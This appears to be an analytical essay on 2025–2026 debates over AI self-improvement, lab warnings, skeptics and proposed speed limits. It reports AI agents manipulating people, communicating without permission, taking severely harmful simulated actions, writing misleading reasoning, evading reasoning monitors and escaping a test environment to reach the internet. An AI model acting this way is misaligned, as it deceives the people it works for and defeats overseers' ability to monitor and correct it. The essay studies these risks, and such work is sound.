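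Much of alignment research has no such score. Nobody has an answer key for whether a system would behave well if it were powerful enough to take control. Even where a score exists, it doesn't reveal that an agent is holding back unless someone knows how high the agent could have scored. The success is therefore a good reason to expect AI to speed up the measurable parts of safety research, but a weaker reason to expect the rest to keep up.

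### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers can train models only on situations they have thought of, so they rely heavily on good behavior carrying over to new ones, and it may not. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In a few runs, the agents tried to manipulate people.

Training can also carry over in ways that developers don't want. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and it believes this training led agents with separate tasks to communicate without permission.

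Anthropic's study of its cybersecurity incidents gives some reason for hope. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of the training. In a simulation based on the incidents, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Even 30 percent is far too high for systems that would work for days with little supervision. The newer models also always wrote that they were in a simulation before doing anything harmful. That was true, so nobody knows how they would act if the target were real.

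Anthropic thinks the extra training may explain some of the improvement, but it found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Before the incidents, it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such tests and expects other gaps remain. So even when a developer shows that training helped in the situations it tested, the model may still behave unexpectedly in others.

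If training can't guarantee good behavior in new situations, people have to catch bad behavior when it happens. Researchers can look for it in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can mislead readers, as Mythos 5's did, so they can also examine the model's internal activity. When Anthropic did this for the Mythos 5 incident, it found only weak signs that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. This evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on when deciding whether a model is safe.

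## Laboratory scientists and their critics, 2025 to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the people who run the leading AI laboratories began to argue themselves that humans could lose control of AI. Several of them had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, but now they wrote essays and papers that gave their reasons and asked governments for specific rules. Some critics responded with arguments about AI, while others voiced suspicions about the people giving the warnings.

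### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industrywide pause, and Fortune's headline called it a global pause.

Anthropic had asked only that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", wording that Scientific American quoted correctly. It expected to slow down only if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. It thought that if one company stopped alone, the main effect would be to let another take the lead.

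Nobody can yet do that kind of verification. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips and electricity have many other uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Anthropic cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can build a verification system, but noted that the inspections and trust behind it took decades to develop. It also said a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but left all three open. Its offer to pause therefore depended on verification that may never exist, and required little of the company in the meantime.

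The essay also answers an objection to the capability premise, that people still choose which problems to work on and that this choice matters most. Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if people always choose the direction, each of them can steer far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect faster research, but the work people still do limits the speedup. If choosing directions makes up 5 percent of the work and never gets faster, research can become at most 20 times as fast.

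The company had some evidence that people may not always be the ones who choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A model acting as judge preferred the best April 2026 model's suggestion to the researcher's own step 64 percent of the time. But the models fell short of researchers' good judgment. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

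### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Like Anthropic, the signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

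The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, but Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed this one. Boaz Barak, who had sided partly with Chollet in 2017 and now worked at OpenAI, also signed.

The letter is more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023. Its signatories named acceleration as the danger, called it "a real risk", and explained that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They offered no evidence that research would accelerate. Some signatories gave further reasons in personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks, each making misuse and misalignment more consequential, and feared that safety work would fall behind. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed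 partly to create common knowledge, which had also been Hendrycks's aim in 2023.

### Pachocki on why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

He distinguished goal alignment, in which a system tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, in which it holds to broad principles even when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. Developers have two main ways to train for value alignment, and he described how each fails. They can reward behavior that fits a written set of principles, but this depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that they had been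 taught to respect elsewhere. Developers can also give a model a good character through the texts it learns from, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts toward whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, a developer has to be able to see when one has failed. OpenAI does this mainly by monitoring a model's written reasoning. The company rewards the model for its results, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

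LeCun had answered Russell in 2019 that designers would notice a bad objective and correct it. But Pachocki, who had better access to the evidence than almost anyone, thought that noticing one was becoming harder as the systems improved. He was hopeful that research could reverse this, for example by training monitors that read a model's internal activity.

His case for acceleration is weaker because it is based on internal results that nobody outside OpenAI can examine. Those results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But according to a companion post described by Fortune (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

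Pachocki also explained why OpenAI was working toward self-improvement anyway. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defenses against other people's AI, and that automated research was the only way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that he was not recommending this speed for the whole research community. His position is consistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone. But any laboratory can give the same reason, and if all of them do, none will slow down. He therefore wanted governments or auditors to enforce shared safety standards, and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until then.

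### The paper by Chan and colleagues

Three weeks later, on September 28, Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported on the paper that supplied much of the evidence in earlier sections. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Barto; Pachocki and Clark, from rival laboratories; and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had built some of the growth models. Another author, Horvitz, had co-written the 2009 report that said researchers were comfortable but didn't explain why, whereas the new paper gives a full set of reasons for concern.

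Chan and colleagues described three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. The first is that AI may advance faster than society can adapt. They expected some defenses to keep up, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software. Defenders are at a disadvantage in biology because, even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

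The second is loss of control. As people do less of the research, and while AI systems can't yet reliably oversee it in their place, a misaligned system could corrupt its successors or escape its test environment. A more capable system might then keep running on outside computers, as part of a network that is hard to contain and acts against people's interests. At the extreme, people could be marginalized or die out.

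The claims about oversight are the best supported, and the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can escape a test environment. The paper spends only a few sentences on its least developed premise, where a lasting misaligned aim would come from. An agent that cheats on a test does not yet have a reason to maintain a hidden network for years. Omohundro's argument would supply one if developers train agents to pursue long-term goals, and Pachocki's account of training explains why developers might not catch such a goal.

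The third danger is that a person or small group could seize power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can't check someone who can vastly outthink them all. Whoever had secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials one by one. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people, so a small group could seize it more easily. All of this could happen without a misaligned system, and a system perfectly aligned with the wrong people could make the danger worse.

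Chan and colleagues raised substantial doubts in the paper. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could also speed up safety research, and if capable systems spread widely, perhaps no single group would gain a decisive advantage. The researchers concluded that an explosion was possible and serious enough to prepare for, but did not estimate its probability.

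They advised governments to start by gathering information, and proposed standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, how companies divide their spending between people and computing, and what goes wrong with systems used internally. Independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it for its own research, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Gathering this information is the strongest of their recommendations, because skeptics have as much reason to want it as believers do.

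They also wanted governments to develop ways of slowing automated research, such as safety conditions for continuing, options for pausing particular work in a data center, and limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They recognized that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by holding back every company except a favored one. They suggested that countries share incident reports and run war games together. They also recommended preparations that would be useful in many scenarios, including emergency plans, medical defenses against engineered diseases, and legal limits on the government's own use of AI. They argued that all of this has to be ready beforehand because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

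By this history's test, the paper is a reasoned answer, and on acceleration it comes close to an exchange. It addresses the main frictions that could slow research and acknowledges where the evidence is missing or goes against its position. It engages less with critics who reject the whole picture. For example, it mentions a skeptical article that *Science* published in March only in a list of people who had theorized about machines designing better machines, alongside Good and Turing.

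### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws based on the case for slowing down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared the mismatch between AI and politics to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry a walking tree that needs a whole day to say hello.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't say how he arrived at those figures, but readers will be able to check the forecast by September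 2027.

He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not plan, deceive or break into computers well enough for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in instructive ways, so he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask what a slowdown is for, but it has the uncomfortable implication that the time becomes useful only once the systems are nearly capable enough to be dangerous.

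In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30), Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believed people could build AI safely.

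The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. That would allow about four to six generations a year and give developers time to test each one. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out infinite growth. But in Ord's step-by-step example, five generations produced a gain of more than 3-million-fold, and with these waits they would take about 10 to 15 months. A minimum wait therefore restrains an explosion only if something also limits the size of each step. The limit Chan and colleagues suggested on how much capabilities may rise within a period would do that, if anyone could measure capabilities well enough to enforce it.

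### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest skeptical case of these years in "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet. They called it "normal" because they expected people to adopt it over decades and remain in control of it, not because they thought it was unimportant.

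They distinguished between inventing a method and putting it to use. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. One widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

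Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people who fear superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change the world. They argued that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a machine that took orders disastrously literally would fail early. They regarded deceptive systems as an engineering problem. They wanted defenses that work even when alignment fails, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it down.

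This is a reasoned answer, mainly to the failed correction premise. It is weakest when applied to the laboratories themselves. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but OpenAI can use one in its own research the same day, and the intelligence explosion argument depends on that kind of adoption. The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that AI gains power only when people decide to grant it, since nobody had granted those agents access to the internet. But it also supports the advice about defenses. OpenAI had suitable monitors but had not switched them on for those tests, and ordinary safety engineering can prevent that sort of failure.

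Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position on November 10, 2026, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", an essay written with Rishi Bommasani. They now called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect that it would automate AI research. They still denied that superintelligence must follow, and they thought changes in people and organizations would set the pace of AI's effects. They pointed to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

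Pachocki, at OpenAI, had made nearly the same observation, writing that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Both sides therefore agree that this gap exists. It is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over all of AI research, but also a reason to worry about what happens if AI takes over most of it. Improvements in a model's efficiency are fairly easy to score, while checking whether it would behave well with real power is not, so capabilities could pull ahead of safety even without a general superintelligence.

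The practical disagreement has also narrowed. Kapoor and his co-authors called society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, and Chan and colleagues made preparing for the impacts one of their three priorities.

### A city instead of a single mind

The sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion", the *Science* article that Chan and colleagues had mentioned only in passing. They rejected the idea that one machine would bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence. They argued that intelligence has grown through language, writing and institutions that let many minds work together, and that even a single reasoning model seems to solve hard problems through a kind of internal debate. They expected the next explosion to look like a growing city of people and AI systems.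 Developers would then need institutions with checks and balances, and could not rely on training each model separately to behave.

Their argument is related to Hanson's from 2008, and it changes the case for worrying about control more than it refutes that case. A society of AI systems could still accelerate research, and it can go wrong in ways that its members would not individually, as happened when the agents that attacked Hugging Face urged each other on. Evans and his co-authors could fairly reply that those agents were a society without the institutions their paper recommends.

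Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has made an economic case for expecting slower progress. He has argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as thought, and that many human abilities will take far longer to automate than reasoning did. In April 2025 he expected the full automation of remote work in about 2045. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

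Erdil's position shows that the word "skeptic" can mislead, because a person can reject the usual predictions about AI and still have good reason to want precautions. If someone accepts his 20 percent and gives misdirection and failed correction a 50 percent chance each, the chance of losing control by this route is 5 percent, most of it within about two years.

### Four familiar skeptics

LeCun, Ng, Mitchell and Chollet all set out newer positions before Chan and colleagues published their paper, so none of what follows is a reply to it.

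LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn how the world works and plan their actions. He continued to call language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In August 2025, he said that Hinton's latest proposal, to give AI something like maternal instincts, was a simpler version of his own. In LeCun's version, AI systems would be built so that they can pursue only the goals people give them, subject to guardrails. The first two guardrails he named were submission to humans and empathy. This may be a good plan for the machines LeCun wants to build, but it does little to address the risk from the language models now automating research, which he had called intrinsically unsafe.

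Ng remained most concerned about hype. In January 2026, he proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge gives a computer several days of real work, such as training for and then doing a call center job, and compares its results with a skilled person's. The test is useful because it sets a standard for general intelligence in advance. But it concerns only the capability premise, and a system could fail at some ordinary jobs and still be excellent at AI research.

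In a July 2025 column in *Science*, "Why AI chatbots lie to us", Mitchell explained deceptive behavior without supposing that models have motives. She argued that models learn to play roles from human writing, and that further training rewards answers people like. If she is right, much of the alarming behavior depends on the scenario in the prompt, and researchers should hesitate to infer a lasting aim from it. This is a serious objection to some of the evidence for Bostrom's treacherous turn. Her explanation is less reassuring about agents that act on real computers, because a break-in does the same damage whether the agent has a motive or is playing a role.

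Chollet changed his views the most. In 2025 he founded a laboratory to build AI that can do science, and said he had cut his estimate of the time until general intelligence from about ten years to about five. His view of AI capability is now closer to that of researchers who worry about losing control. The change does not affect his 2017 argument against an intelligence explosion, which relied on bottlenecks rather than on capable AI being far off.

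### Arguments from motive

Many of the replies to the laboratories were about their motives for giving warnings. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, is the most prominent person to argue this way. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks thought even a researcher's resignation from Anthropic might have been "orchestrated". According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

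Others made the charge more carefully. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the companies did not need to capture these regulations because they had originated them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies wanted to lock in their position and keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, and people can test it against the text of a bill. Rules that apply only to the few companies with the most capable models would mostly burden Anthropic and its closest rivals, while requiring expensive audits of every developer would protect them.

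In an August dispute with Amodei that Fortune (2026) described, Sacks also argued that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in line for approval while China accepted no such limits. In September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears a panic. The point about China is a real objection to one country slowing down alone, and Anthropic had raised it too. But it concerns the remedy, and if AI research did run out of control, it would be no safer with China in the lead.

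The opposite complaint is that the companies don't act as if they believe their own warnings. On November 18, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicized a statement calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of wearing "two faces", warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute noted that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause unsafe development. It also quoted the company's filing for a stock market listing, in which Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

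These facts are awkward for Anthropic, but the institute overstated its own case. It opened by saying experts agree that self-improving AI "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". The surveys show no such agreement, and fewer than a third of researchers thought that even the argument for rapid acceleration was likely to be right. The list of signatories doesn't show agreement either. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued that fears of runaway AI are misplaced, could sign because the statement was about one company's power and conduct.

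Sacks and Tegmark can't both be right about what Amodei believes, although either could be right about what he does. More importantly, neither charge shows whether a premise is true. Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder depends on algorithms, chips and experiments, not on who profits. Skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company is a bet against language models, and in November 2025 he dismissed an Anthropic report on AI-run hacking as an attempt to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Commercial interest doesn't make LeCun wrong about language models or Anthropic wrong about hacking.

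Motives matter when someone asks to be believed without showing the evidence. Readers can judge Pachocki's explanation of why monitoring is failing by its reasoning, but they have only his word for his internal results on self-improvement. The stock market filing is somewhat better evidence than an essay, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so companies have an incentive to exaggerate dangers there.

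Motives also matter in deciding who should write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely. But he objected to letting the industry police itself when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. His appeal to motives is sound because it concerns whom to trust with power, not whether the premises are true.

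If Anthropic is racing to develop AI while warning of the dangers, as critics charge, that is evidence for the use premise, that developers will hand AI research to AI systems. If a company that publicly fears handing over this research does so anyway because it expects its rivals to, less worried companies will probably do the same.

### Why Clune builds it anyway

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he wrote that he had lost sleep over the question for years, and told people who worry about safety, "I am one of you".

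His first reason is that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and end poverty without further damage to the environment. Delay therefore means that people will die of diseases it could have cured. But the benefits are a strong reason to build superintelligence eventually and a weaker reason to build it quickly, because most of them would still come if it arrived ten years later, whereas nobody could recover from extinction.

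Clune also thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. Even if he is right, the date isn't fixed, and the paper he co-wrote recommends ways to slow the process. His company makes the world safer if it replaces a more careless one, but if it is just one more competitor, it may shorten the time everyone has for safety research. He gave no evidence about which is more likely, and any would be hard to get before the company succeeds or fails.

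His most specific reason is that self-improving methods can help with safety. He and his colleagues have built systems that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and for prompts that make it misbehave, so that developers can fix what the systems find. They can test far more cases than people can, but they work best for failures that a program can recognize. The systems would find nothing wrong with a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave successfully.
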